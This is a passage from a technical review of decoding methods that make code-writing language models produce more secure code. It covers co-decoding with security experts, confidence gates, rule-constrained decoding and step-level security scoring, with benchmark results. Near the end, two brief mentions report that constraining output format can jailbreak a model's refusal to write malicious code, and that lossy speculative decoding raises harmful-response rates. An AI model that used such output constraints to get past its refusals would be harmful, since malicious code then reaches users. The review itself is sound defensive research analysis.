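| `'` (pastes the address in) | 0.49 | 0.10 | 4.90 | 0.10 |
| `?` (placeholder) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| `:` (named placeholder) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

All three tokens would pass, so the output simply follows the expert, and the chance of a secure start rises from 51% to 90%.

The result is very different if the target gives the insecure token a much higher probability than the secure one. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The target gives the insecure quotation mark 0.90 and the secure question mark 0.10, while the expert gives them 0.20 and 0.80. The question mark's ratio is now 0.125, so the software rejects it whenever the expert proposes it. It can appear only if the target then draws it, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.10, or 0.08, slightly lower than the 0.10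 without the expert. CoSec can help only if the target already gives the secure token a reasonably high probability, much as SafeDecoding needs a refusal among the likely tokens.

The threshold controls how much influence the expert has. Li and colleagues tried five values on three models and chose 0.3 as the best balance between security and correctness. Lower thresholds produced more secure programs, and higher ones generally produced more correct programs. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the security rate was 76.8% at a threshold of 0.1 but 62.1% at 0.9, well below the 71.7% that the model achieved without an expert. The formula suggests that this happens because, at 0.9, the software rejects nearly every token that the expert rates as more likely than the target does, including the secure ones the expert learned from the fixes. Most of the tokens it accepts are ones that the target already rated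 at least as likely as the expert did. The other two models, however, stayed above their original security rates at 0.9.

CoSec's procedure resembles speculative decoding, which SecDecoding uses to save time. In standard speculative decoding, the large model checks a draft so that each possible output is as likely as if the large model had written it alone. CoSec's check is more lenient because the expert is supposed to change the output.

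### Results for CoSec

Li and colleagues measured security with 24 prompts covering the nine CWE types in the training data. Each prompt was a short programming task prone to a particular flaw. They sampled 25 programs per prompt, removed duplicates and programs that did not compile, and checked the rest with CodeQL. They measured correctness on HumanEval. The table shows the results with both models at a temperature of 0.4.

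| Target model | Expert | Security rate | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 350M | 55.4% → 67.1% | 6.4% → 5.5% | 14.9% → 14.3% |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 350M | 56.0% → 66.1% | 12.9% → 10.1% | 34.2% → 36.0% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 350M | 68.2% → 72.9% | 17.7% → 13.4% | 41.6% → 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 1.3B | 68.9% → 79.6% | 27.9% → 27.8% | 57.8% → 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.3B | 71.7% → 74.9% | 43.7% → 38.5% | 80.7% → 85.1% |
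| StarCoderBase-1B | 1B | 63.7% → 73.3% | 0.7% → 0.9% | 6.8% → 11.2% |

The security rate rose for every model. But in three of the six cases, the expert was a tuned copy of a model the same size as the target, so only the other three test whether a small model can guide a larger one. The gains were smaller for larger targets. Averaged over several temperature settings, the security rate rose by 21% for the smallest CodeGen model, 16% for the middle one and 8% for the largest. For DeepSeek-Coder, it rose by 13% with the small target and 5% with the large one. These are relative changes, so a 16% rise from a rate of about 57% is roughly nine percentage points.

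The paper gives two ranges for its main result. The introduction reports average improvements per model of 5.02% to 21.26%, which match the figures above. The abstract puts the upper end at 37.14%, which is CodeGen-2.7B's average improvement in a separate test on four CWE types that were absent from the training data. Results varied widely between those types. The model's security rate rose from 37% to 76% for hard-coded passwords and other credentials (CWE-798), but fell from 70% to 48% for incorrect file permissions (CWE-732). Each type had only three prompts. The other two models in this test improved by about 13% and 10% on average.

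Li and colleagues report that CoSec changed correctness by between −8.5% and +97.9% on average, but this range is a poor guide to what a developer would notice. The largest relative gains came from StarCoderBase-1B, which solved so few problems that a small improvement was a large percentage increase. With one attempt per problem (pass@1), five of the six models solved fewer problems with CoSec than without it, although the change for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was negligible. CodeGen-6.1B lost about a quarter of its correct answers. Its pass@1 fell further, to 9.8%, when the expert sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and the target stayed at 0.4.

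With 100 attempts, most models did as well as before or better. Li and colleagues suggest that vulnerable programs often also fail to work, so removing flaws improves correctness too. They show an example, but this seems a weak explanation for gains on HumanEval, since most of its problems have nothing to do with security. Drawing tokens from two models may instead make the programs more varied, which would lower the chance that any one attempt works but raise the chance that at least one of many does.

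### Later tests of CoSec

Two papers from 2026 retested CoSec while presenting rival methods. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CoSec with methods that change a small part of the target model's weights. David Lo worked on both this paper and CoSec. Across six models and the same nine CWE types, CoSec raised the security rate by an average of only 1.46% relative.

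The new results are consistent with the old ones where the models overlap. Averaged over three temperatures, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained about two percentage points in both papers. The largest CodeGen model gained six points in the original tests and four in the new ones. The low overall average comes mainly from newer models that Li and colleagues had not tried. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's security rate fell from 74% to 64%, and the 7B version's fell from 79% to 76%.

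Sun and colleagues blame experts that are much smaller than their targets. The Qwen expert had only half a billion weights, while Llama 3.1 8B, whose expert was the same size as the target, gained the most, rising from 68% to 75%. Size probably isn't the only factor, since CodeGen's expert was even smaller than Qwen's and still helped. But if a good expert has to be nearly as large as the target, co-decoding is much less appealing.

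The retest also suggests that CoSec is sensitive to wording. Sun and colleagues took one prompt that invites SQL injection and changed it in ways that should not matter, such as rewriting a comment or switching to a different database library. On these variants, four of the six models wrote vulnerable code more often with CoSec than without it. But CoSec raised the security rate of five of the six models by one to six percentage points on 17 CWE types that were missing from the training data.

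Pass@k results from the same study fit the idea that CoSec makes output more varied. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 82.7% to 75.3%, while its pass@10 rose from 87.0% to 96.7%. Results in other programming languages were worse. Llama 3.1 8B's pass@1, averaged over C++, JavaScript and TypeScript, fell from 34% to 13%.

A joint score shows whether the added security outweighs the lost correctness. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested CoSec on CodeGuard+, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues introduced alongside their work on constrained decoding. CodeGuard+ checks each program with both unit tests and a security analyser. On 17 tasks that covered the CWE types in the training data, CoSec raised the joint score at one attempt for four models and lowered it for two, with changes ranging from −4.7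 to +2.7 percentage points. The security rate rose for five of the six models, but all six wrote fewer working programs, which cancelled most of the benefit.

Sun and colleagues found larger losses on the full CodeGuard+ benchmark (91 prompts covering 34 CWE types). The joint score fell for seven of eight models, and the average dropped from 44% to 37%. They counted a program as secure only if two different analysers found no flaw. Both teams had an interest in showing that their own methods were better, but they used different models and security checks, and neither found a substantial joint gain from CoSec.

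### What CoSec+ added

CoSec+ (2025), from much the same group as CoSec, addresses the loss of correctness. The small expert model can propose every token in a program, so if its programming skills are weak, it may introduce mistakes that the larger target model would not have made. CoSec+ therefore first trains the expert to imitate the target, a step called knowledge distillation. The expert then goes through security training and proposes tokens under the same acceptance rule as before. CoSec+ reports relative improvements of 0.8% to 37.7% in the security rate, and of 0.7% to 51.1% in correctness for most of the models tested.

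Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoGATE* that the rule for deciding when to follow the expert has a basic flaw. Using a better expert does not change this rule.

### The flaw in the rule

The acceptance rule divides the target's probability for a token by that of the expert, which proposed the token. For a given target probability, the software therefore accepts a token more readily when the expert assigns it a lower probability. Suppose the target assigns a token 0.10. If the expert assigns it 0.60, the ratio is 0.17 and the software rejects the token. If the expert assigns it 0.20, the ratio is 0.50 and the software accepts it. If the expert assigns it only 0.02, the ratio is 5 and the token passes easily.

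The ratio also does not distinguish an expert with a clear preference from one with hardly any, as the following example shows.

| | Confident expert | Expert with nearly flat probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability for its token (*S*) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Target's probability for that token (*B*) | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Ratio *B*/*S* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CoSec's rule | Accept | Accept |

In the first case, the expert puts most of its probability on one token, and the target gives that token a reasonable probability. In the second, the expert spreads its probability over dozens of tokens and draws one more or less at random. That token therefore carries little information about security, but the software would still add it to the program.

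Hu and colleagues work out the extreme case in which the expert gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, each has a probability of 1/*V*, so a token passes if the target's probability is above 0.3/*V*. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that threshold is 0.000006. If 500 tokens pass, the software has a 1% chance of accepting a random token at that step. The expert's security training has no influence in this case.

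How often this does damage depends on the target. If the target assigns one token a high probability, few others pass the threshold, and the software usually rejects the expert's proposal and uses the target's token. If the target is uncertain too, many tokens can pass. Hu and colleagues expect both models to be uncertain most often in unfamiliar code, and they argue that many of the choices that determine a program's security occur there. Much code will be unfamiliar to an expert trained on 710 pairs covering nine CWE types.

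### The confidence gate

Hu and colleagues propose CoGate, which checks the expert's confidence before applying CoSec's rule. In its simplest form, confidence is the probability of the expert's most likely token. If this is above a threshold τ, the software draws a token from the expert and applies CoSec's rule. Otherwise, the token for that step comes from the target alone. With τ = 0.5, CoGate would use the expert in the first case in the table, where the expert's highest probability is at least 0.60, but not in the second, where it might be 0.03.

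A second version of the gate uses entropy, which measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

$$c = 1 - \frac{H(S)}{\log V}, \qquad H(S) = -\sum_x S(x)\log S(x)$$

The confidence $c$ is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and 1 when a single token has all the probability. The two versions differ when the expert splits the probability among a few tokens. Suppose it gives three tokens 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, and all others zero. The highest probability is below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would close the first gate. The entropy version gives a confidence of about 0.92 for a vocabulary of 50,000, because nearly every token has zero probability.

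Neither gate catches every bad proposal. An expert can be confident and wrong, or confident overall and still draw an unlikely token. For example, if it gives the question mark a probability of 0.90 and the quotation mark 0.05, the gate is open, and the software will still draw the quotation mark one time in 20. The target gives the quotation mark 0.49 in the database example, so it passes.

To check whether uncertain experts do harm, Hu and colleagues continued partial programs written by StarCoder-7B with guidance from a confident expert, with guidance from an uncertain one, and with the target's own choice of token. They sampled 25 continuations of each kind and compared how many were both correct and secure. With τ at 0.1, which lets very uncertain experts intervene, guidance produced worse programs on average than the target's own choice. Guidance helped most with τ between about 0.5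 and 0.7, and stopped helping above 0.9, where the expert hardly ever intervened. These results support their diagnosis that uncertain experts do harm, though only for one pair of models.

### Results for CoGate

The main experiment covered six target models from four families, with 1 to 14 billion weights. The experts had 350 million to 1.5 billion weights and were trained as for CoSec+. Hu and colleagues sampled 25 programs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and kept CoSec's acceptance threshold of 0.3. The table gives the joint score on CWEval with ten attempts.

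| Target model | Original | CoSec+ | CoGate, highest probability | CoGate, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 27.5% | 30.8% | 32.6% | 33.1% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 34.6% | 36.8% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | 27.9% | 31.0% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| StarCoder-7B | 29.6% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 30.2% | 33.4% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.0% | 44.2% | 49.4% | 56.8% |

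The entropy gate gave the best score for every model. It beat CoSec+ by two to three percentage points on four of them, and by much more on CodeGen-6.1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. With a single attempt, Qwen's joint score rose from 13.6% to 19.8%, a considerable relative gain, but about four in five first attempts were still broken or insecure.

The security rate, measured with CodeQL on CWE types from the expert's training data, shows a less consistent pattern.

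| Target model | Original | CoSec+ | CoGate, highest probability | CoGate, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 52.7% | 56.2% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 61.3% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| StarCoder-1B | 40.9% | 56.4% | 58.3% | 37.7% |
| StarCoder-7B | 70.8% | 77.2% | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.1% | 71.5% | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 69.6% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% |

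CoSec+ left three of the six models with a lower security rate than they had originally. CoGate lowered the rate in only one case, StarCoder-1B under the entropy gate, where it fell from 40.9% to 37.7%. The same gate gave that model its best joint score, so the two tests gave conflicting results. Qwen had the largest gain in the joint score, but its security rate rose by less than one percentage point.

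Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the CWE types in CWEval, which they describe as absent from the expert's training, so the expert should be uncertain more often and the gate should matter more. This is plausible, but the joint score combines security with whether the program works, and they do not report separately how many of the CWEval programs worked. Qwen's improvement could therefore reflect better security, better programming or both. On HumanEval, Qwen's pass@1 hardly changed, from 70.2% to 70.9%. StarCoder-7B's fell from 19.5% to 15.2% under the entropy gate, even though its security rate rose by almost 12 points.

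Hu and colleagues' choice of τ also favours CoGate on CWEval. For each model family, they selected the value that gave the highest joint score with ten attempts on a held-out part of that benchmark, then used it for all the reported tests. Holding out tasks is good practice, but the gate was still tuned for the benchmark and measure on which it shows its most consistent gains. CoSec+ has no such setting and used the default acceptance threshold. The benefit of a gate will probably be smaller on different kinds of code.

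The effect of temperature is better evidence for the proposed mechanism. A higher temperature flattens the expert's probabilities, which should worsen the flaw. With CoSec+, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's joint score was four percentage points above the original at a temperature of 0.4 and two points below it at 1.0. With the entropy gate, it was above the original by six points at 0.4 and seven at 1.0. At the lower temperature, the expert was usually confident, and the gate improved little on CoSec+.

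### What co-decoding requires

The two models must share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. If one model treats `execute` as a single token and the other splits it in two, the software cannot compare their probabilities at that step. Li and colleagues therefore choose an expert from the same model family as the target, but they note that many large open models have no smaller model in their family. A developer who switches to a new family also has to train a new expert.

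Li and colleagues present CoSec as suitable for models that companies offer as a service, because it does not use the target's weights or internal values. But its software needs the target's probability for whichever token the expert proposes, so the service would have to reveal the probability of any token in the vocabulary. It would also have to let the developer choose the next token at each step. Li and colleagues tested only open models, as did Hu and colleagues.

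Training an expert is quick. Wang and colleagues needed between 0.16 and 0.39 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the model. Running the expert adds time to every generation, and estimates of the slowdown differ widely. In the original tests, CoSec made the larger targets between 8% and 27% slower. Wang and colleagues found that generation took about twice as long as with the target alone, and Sun and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 3.2 times as long. CoGate's check adds almost no time because it uses probabilities that the expert has already computed. It does not save time either, since the expert has to run at every step before the software can decide whether to ignore it.

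## Can security rules be enforced while code is being written?

Constrained decoding can require or forbid particular text, while co-decoding only makes secure tokens more likely. In 2024, Fu and colleagues proposed two ways to use constrained decoding for security and tested them on CodeGuard+, their benchmark of 91 prompts. The results in this section concern vulnerable code unless stated otherwise.

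### Writing a rule

A person writes each rule for a particular prompt, as a keyword or a template. For one C prompt where the code could write past the end of a block of memory, the rule requires the function `snprintf`, which takes a size limit, and forbids `sprintf`, which does not. For prompts where the code reads an array, the rule is the template `if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})`, and the software fills in the names of the index and the size from the prompt. The rules for the database prompts require nothing and forbid the usual ways of inserting a variable into a string, such as `+` and `%`.

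Another prompt gives the model a C program that has just reserved 1,024 bytes of memory under the name `buf`. The comments ask for code that copies 100 characters of input into this memory and prints them. The function that reserves memory, `malloc`, returns the special value `NULL` when it fails, and a program that then uses `buf` will probably crash (CWE-476). The published rule requires the text `if (buf == NULL)`. This completion would satisfy it:

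```c
char* buf = malloc(1024);
if (buf == NULL) {      // the required text
    return 1;
}
fgets(buf, 101, stdin);
printf("%s", buf);
```

### Constrained Beam Sampling

The first method is a form of beam search that keeps 25 partial programs at once. At every step, the software does three things:

1. It extends each partial program by sampling from the model's probabilities, avoiding tokens that could lead to a forbidden phrase.
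2. It creates further candidates by adding the next token of a required phrase, even if the model considers that token unlikely.
3. It groups the candidates by how much of the required text they contain, and keeps the most likely ones from each group.

The grouping protects the forced tokens. Suppose that the software keeps only two partial programs, that the required phrase is six tokens long, and that these are the candidates after the `malloc` line, with invented probabilities:

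| Next token | Probability | Required tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| `fgets` | 0.55 | 0 of 6 |
| `scanf` | 0.25 | 0 of 6 |
| `if` | 0.05 | 1 of 6 |

Ordinary beam search would keep `fgets` and `scanf` and drop the check. Constrained Beam Sampling keeps `fgets` and `if`. At the next step it can force the opening bracket, then `buf`, and so on until the phrase is complete. The program that began with `fgets` also remains a candidate, and the software can still add the check to it later.

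The method does not always produce a program that satisfies the rule. Fu and colleagues therefore generated up to 100 programs per prompt, stopping once ten satisfied it, and scored only the programs that did. A prompt with no such program scored zero.

### Revising the whole program at once

Security rules are harder to enforce when code is generated left to right, because a partial program that has not yet checked its input may still do so later. Fu and colleagues' second method works on a complete draft instead. It adapts MuCoLa, a technique for generating ordinary text that must contain given words.

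The software represents each token of the draft by its embedding, the list of numbers that the model uses for that token. It then tries to lower a quantity named the energy:

$$E(\tilde e) = -\log P(\tilde e \mid x) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(\epsilon_i - f_i(\tilde e)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde e$ is the draft and $x$ the prompt. The first term is small when the model assigns the draft a high probability. The function $f_i$ measures how far the draft is from containing required phrase $i$, and the draft meets that requirement when $f_i$ is at most $\epsilon_i$. The weight $\lambda_i$ grows while the requirement is unmet. Forbidden phrases add a similar term with the sign reversed.

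In each round, the software calculates how to change the embeddings to lower the energy, shifts them all slightly in that direction and adds random noise. It then replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. Fu and colleagues allowed up to 500 rounds.

Fu and colleagues could run this method on only one of their models, StarCoder2-3B. Its security rate was 80%, the highest of any method on that model, but only 46% of its programs worked, compared with 78% under ordinary beam sampling. The joint score was 39.6%, below beam sampling's 46.1%. They give three reasons. Phrases in code contain more tokens than the single words MuCoLa usually handles, and the method confuses similar punctuation such as `[` and `(`. Position also matters more in code, since a check for `NULL` is useless after the program has used the memory.

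### Results in 2024

Fu and colleagues tested seven open models, and GPT-4 without constraints. They counted a program as secure only if the analysers CodeQL and Sonar both found no flaw. The table gives the joint score for one attempt. SVEN is CodeGen-2.7B with prefix tuning for security.

| Model | Nucleus sampling | Beam sampling | Constrained Beam Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 26.07% | 33.77% | 51.25% |
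| SVEN | 29.14% | 36.30% | 46.26% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.88% | 46.12% | 59.56% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 43.63% | 50.46% | 59.34% |
| Llama3-8B | 46.54% | 49.93% | 58.48% |
| DeepseekCoder-33B | 46.54% | 46.58% | 57.97% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 44.53% | 48.99% | 60.85% |

CodeGen-2.7B scored 51.25% with constraints, compared with 36.3% for SVEN without them. The gap was similar on CWE types absent from SVEN's training data, at 44% versus 28%. GPT-4 scored 47.45%, lower than every constrained model except SVEN, but it was not given a rule specifying which flaw to avoid.

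Part of the improvement comes from beam sampling alone. Switching from nucleus to beam sampling, with no constraint, raised CodeGen's joint score by almost eight percentage points. This seems to be mainly because more programs worked, since CodeGen's pass@1 rose from 50% to 61% while its security rate hardly changed. Across the seven models, the security rate changed by less than five points and fell for four. The difference between the last two columns, 9 to 17 points, is therefore the fairer measure of the constraints' effect.

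Even that difference may overstate the method's benefit, because the constrained scores leave out programs that broke the rule. Discarding such programs after ordinary beam sampling might also have raised the score, but Fu and colleagues do not report that comparison. The constraints also lowered pass@1 for some models. CodeLlama-34B's fell from 82% with beam sampling to 70% with constraints, although CodeGen's stayed at 61%.

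Ordinary decoding choices can also affect answers to harmful requests. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) studied "lossy" speculative decoding, which saves time by checking a small model's draft less strictly. The harmful-response rate rose much faster than usefulness fell. Drafted tokens near the start of the answer played an important role, so the paper proposes checking them more strictly.

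### Later tests of constrained decoding

Two later studies found smaller or less reliable gains. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested Constrained Beam Sampling on two larger sets of Python tasks, each with more than 1,000, and counted a program as secure only if none of three analysers found a problem. On the first set, the joint score improved clearly for CodeLlama and Mistral but fell for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. On the second, where GPT-4o fully solved only 9% of the tasks, hardly any of the security methods they tried improved the score.

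Dai and colleagues also found that constrained decoding broke 40% of the programs that DeepSeek-Coder had originally written both correctly and securely on the first set. Of the programs that had worked but were insecure, 21% became secure but stopped working. In two thirds of these, the code containing the flaw had disappeared. One program kept only its imports and the opening line of its function, so it would pass any security check.

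The second study gives a more favourable picture. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used constrained decoding as a point of comparison for their own activation-steering method. These are the joint scores with one attempt:

| Model | Benchmark | Original | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CodeGuard+ | 49.7% | 59.2% |
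| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | CodeGuard+ | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CWEval | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | CWEval | 16.8% | 19.2% |

The gain is about ten percentage points on CodeGuard+, the benchmark for which Fu and colleagues wrote their rules, and just over two on CWEval. The relative gains are much closer, at 18% to 19% on CodeGuard+ and 14% to 17% on CWEval. The models solve far fewer CWEval tasks to begin with, so there are fewer working programs that a rule could make secure.

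### What a rule leaves open

Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing the rules. That may be true of any one rule, but someone has to write a rule for every task and know which flaw the code for that task is likely to have. For their tests, Dai and colleagues ran scanners on the original model's programs and chose rules for the flaws they found. They acknowledge that this gave the method an advantage. A developer would not normally have a list of those flaws, and one who did might prefer to fix them directly.

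Matching a rule's pattern is also not the same as being secure. The rule for the `malloc` prompt accepts a program that has the right text in the wrong place, or one that checks for `NULL` but continues whatever the result. It also rejects `if (!buf)`, a common way to write the same check in C. The published rules for database prompts block three ways of inserting a variable into a string but omit Python's f-strings, which do the same thing.

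This gap shows in the security rates, which ranged from 71% to 79% with Constrained Beam Sampling even though every scored program satisfied its rules. Part of the shortfall comes from prompts that scored zero because no program satisfied the rules, but the analysers must also have found flaws in some programs that did.

Analysers also miss flaws. One program written under the constraints ran a user-supplied shell script without checking its contents. CodeQL reported no flaw, but Dai and colleagues counted it as command injection (CWE-78). The task had asked for a program that runs the script, so no rule about the form of the command could have determined whether the command was safe.

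### Rules from labelled code and from analysers

An earlier method avoids handwritten patterns by training the model to recognise vulnerable lines. Storhaug, Li and Hu (2023) applied it to smart contracts in *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding*. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and are very hard to change once published. The researchers had already tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on smart contracts, and they tuned it further on contracts with 941 known flaws. Each vulnerable line in this training data started with a special token naming the type of flaw, so the model learned to write that token before writing such a line.

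During generation, the software sets the probability of every vulnerability label to zero. If the model was about to write the label for an integer overflow, it has to choose another token, which ideally begins a different line. The constraint applies only to labels, so a vulnerable line that the model fails to label can still be generated.

Storhaug and colleagues cut off 176 contracts just before a known flaw and had the model complete them. Without the method, 71% of the completions they could classify contained the original type of flaw. After the extra tuning, the model correctly labelled 62% of the vulnerable completions, and preventing it from writing the labels made 67% of those secure. From these rates they estimate that the share of secure completions doubled, from 30% to 60%.

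That estimate looks optimistic for two reasons. First, the 62% figure leaves out repeated flaws of the same type in the same contract. Including them lowers it to 47%, which would put the final share of secure completions nearer 50%. Second, in about half of the examples, the model wrote only blank space in place of the flaw. Storhaug and colleagues consider no code better than vulnerable code, but a developer still has to write the missing part. The method also needs examples of each type of flaw, with the exact lines marked.

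Static analysers come with many ready-made rules. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep with a set of 225 rules each time a model finished a line. When Semgrep reported a problem, the software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and some advice to the prompt, and let the model continue. This is less strict than constrained decoding because the model can ignore the advice, but nobody has to predict the flaw for each task.

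The method raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's joint score from 52.5% to 64.4% on tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. These scores come from a language-model judge that Lunghi and colleagues checked against human assessments. The method used 1.7 times as many output tokens. The best method that repaired finished programs reached 66.2% but used 9.8 times as many.

Tests on two other benchmarks showed the method's limits. On one, Semgrep and a second analyser, Bandit, flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the models received almost no warnings. On the other, the most common warning came from a Semgrep rule against accepting connections from any network address, which the servers had to do so that the tests could reach them. Models followed the warning and broke the program in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task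 first.

Lunghi and colleagues also show why the analyser that guides a model should not evaluate its code. On the tasks that favoured analysers, analyser-guided methods produced significantly more working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but according to the independent judge, they significantly improved security in only two of them.

### Well-formed code can still be insecure

Constraints work best when software can check a rule exactly, as it can with a programming language's rules for types (numbers, text and other kinds of data). In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) enforced these rules for TypeScript, a widely used language for web programs. Each time the model proposes a token, their software checks whether any continuation could still produce a program with correct types. If none could, it sets the token's probability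 to zero and draws another.

In one example, a program is about to pass a number, `num`, to a function that accepts only text. Without the constraint, CodeLlama-34B would have passed the number unchanged, which causes an error when the program is compiled. With the constraint, the model added `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. The method more than halved such compilation errors when models wrote new code or translated it from another language, and it increased the number of working programs by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms.

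*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026), a replication with the same six models, found instead that the models usually wrote more working programs without the constraint. At a low temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82% of the HumanEval problems without it and 72% with it. The checker covers only part of TypeScript and rejects some valid code, such as a call to a function that appears later in the file. The model then has to generate a less probable continuation, and sometimes produces text until it runs out of time or tokens. In separate tests of syntax rules, a checker that accepted all valid code increased the number of working programs by 2.5% to 54%, with the largest gain for the smallest model.

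The security rules in CodeGuard+ also reject some valid code, as the `if (!buf)` example shows. This may be why some of the larger models wrote fewer working programs when these rules were applied.

Correct types do not make a program secure. The vulnerable database line from earlier joins the visitor's e-mail address to the text of a command. The result is also text, which the database function accepts, so a type checker would find nothing wrong. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee, that scripts run to completion without errors. The vulnerable line also meets that standard, at least with an ordinary address.

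Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that constraining the form of a model's output can weaken its trained refusal to write malicious code. In their tests, further tuning restored the refusal.

The type checker's test would also be hard to copy for security. The type checker rejects a token when no valid program could follow, but most unfinished programs can still become secure because the missing check may come later. A check that comes after the dangerous operation is too late, and ordinary decoding cannot go back to insert it earlier. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) therefore proposes letting the model revise its code during generation. Livshits's position paper *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) recommends enforcing strict rules in diffusion models, which work on the whole program at once instead of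 writing it from left to right. He points out that most security fixes change only a line or two, so software could add a bounds check to the function that needs it and leave the rest alone.

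## Can scoring unfinished code or adjusting activations make the result safer?

When a program is too incomplete for a fixed security rule to judge, a trained model can estimate how risky the code looks so far, and software can use that estimate to choose between candidates. Activation steering acts earlier, changing values inside the network before it computes token probabilities. The results in this section concern vulnerable code, except those at the end, which concern harmful requests.

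### Scoring code step by step

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer rather than only the finished result. A step is a block of code ending with a blank line. They added an output to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that estimates, after each step, whether that step is secure or vulnerable given the code before it.

Most of the training labels come from pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one with the fix. A step in the flawed version counts as vulnerable if the fix changed it, and all other steps in both versions count as secure. Functions that call a flawed function also get the vulnerable label. Where no fixed version exists, every step takes the label of the whole function, which is much cruder because only 7% to 27% of the steps in a typical vulnerable example contain the flaw. Yu and colleagues left out two collections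 in which the vulnerable functions were far longer than the secure ones, because the model could have learned to recognise length instead of flaws.

The score of a step, $r_i$, is the probability that it is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable, so it lies between −1 and 1. To score a whole program, the software takes a weighted sum that gives risky steps more weight:

$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

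Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6. Their plain average is 0.37, which looks fairly safe. With τ = 1, the risky step gets 68% of the weight, and the program's score is −0.14.

The rule for combining step scores affects how often the chosen program is secure. Yu and colleagues tested several rules for choosing one of ten candidate programs on prompts from SVEN. The chosen program was secure 85% of the time when the rule was based on the worst step, but only 62% of the time when it used an average that gave more weight to the safest steps. Perfect selection would have reached 92%.

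### What the scores add

Yu and colleagues describe a method in which the model proposes several versions of each step and the software continues with the highest-scoring ones. Their tests, however, appear to rank complete programs, with 20 candidates for each CWEval task. The tests are therefore better evidence that the scores help choose among finished programs than that they can guide a program while the model writes it.

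The table shows the CWEval results when the software picks one program per task.

| Generator | Method of choosing | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Probability | 56.8% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | General reward model | 57.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SecCodePRM | 59.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability | 67.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | General reward model | 73.1% | 47.9% |
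| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SecCodePRM | 78.2% | 54.6% |

The paper's headline gains, 11.09% in correctness and 12.98% in the joint score, are percentage-point improvements over choosing by probability with the larger generator. With the smaller generator, the gains were 2.85 and 10.21 points.

Security training accounts for only part of this improvement. A general reward model without it achieved about half of the joint gain with the larger generator and more than half with the smaller one. SecCodePRM beat the general model by eight of CWEval's 119 tasks with the larger generator and by five with the smaller one. When the software could pick five programs per task, the general model did slightly better than SecCodePRM with the smaller generator.

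Unfinished code is still hard to judge. On partial programs from SVEN, SecCodePRM caught 56% of the vulnerable steps, and more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The best general language model in the comparison caught only about 16%. Scores can still be useful for ranking despite many such errors, but software that stopped or rewrote the code at every warning would often interfere unnecessarily.

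On complete programs, SecCodePRM correctly classified both the flawed and the fixed version of a function in 94% of the pairs from the PrimeVul collection. The two versions are nearly identical apart from the fix, so the model must be responding to something in the fix. But the training and test pairs came from the same collection, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its performance on new kinds of flaw is uncertain.

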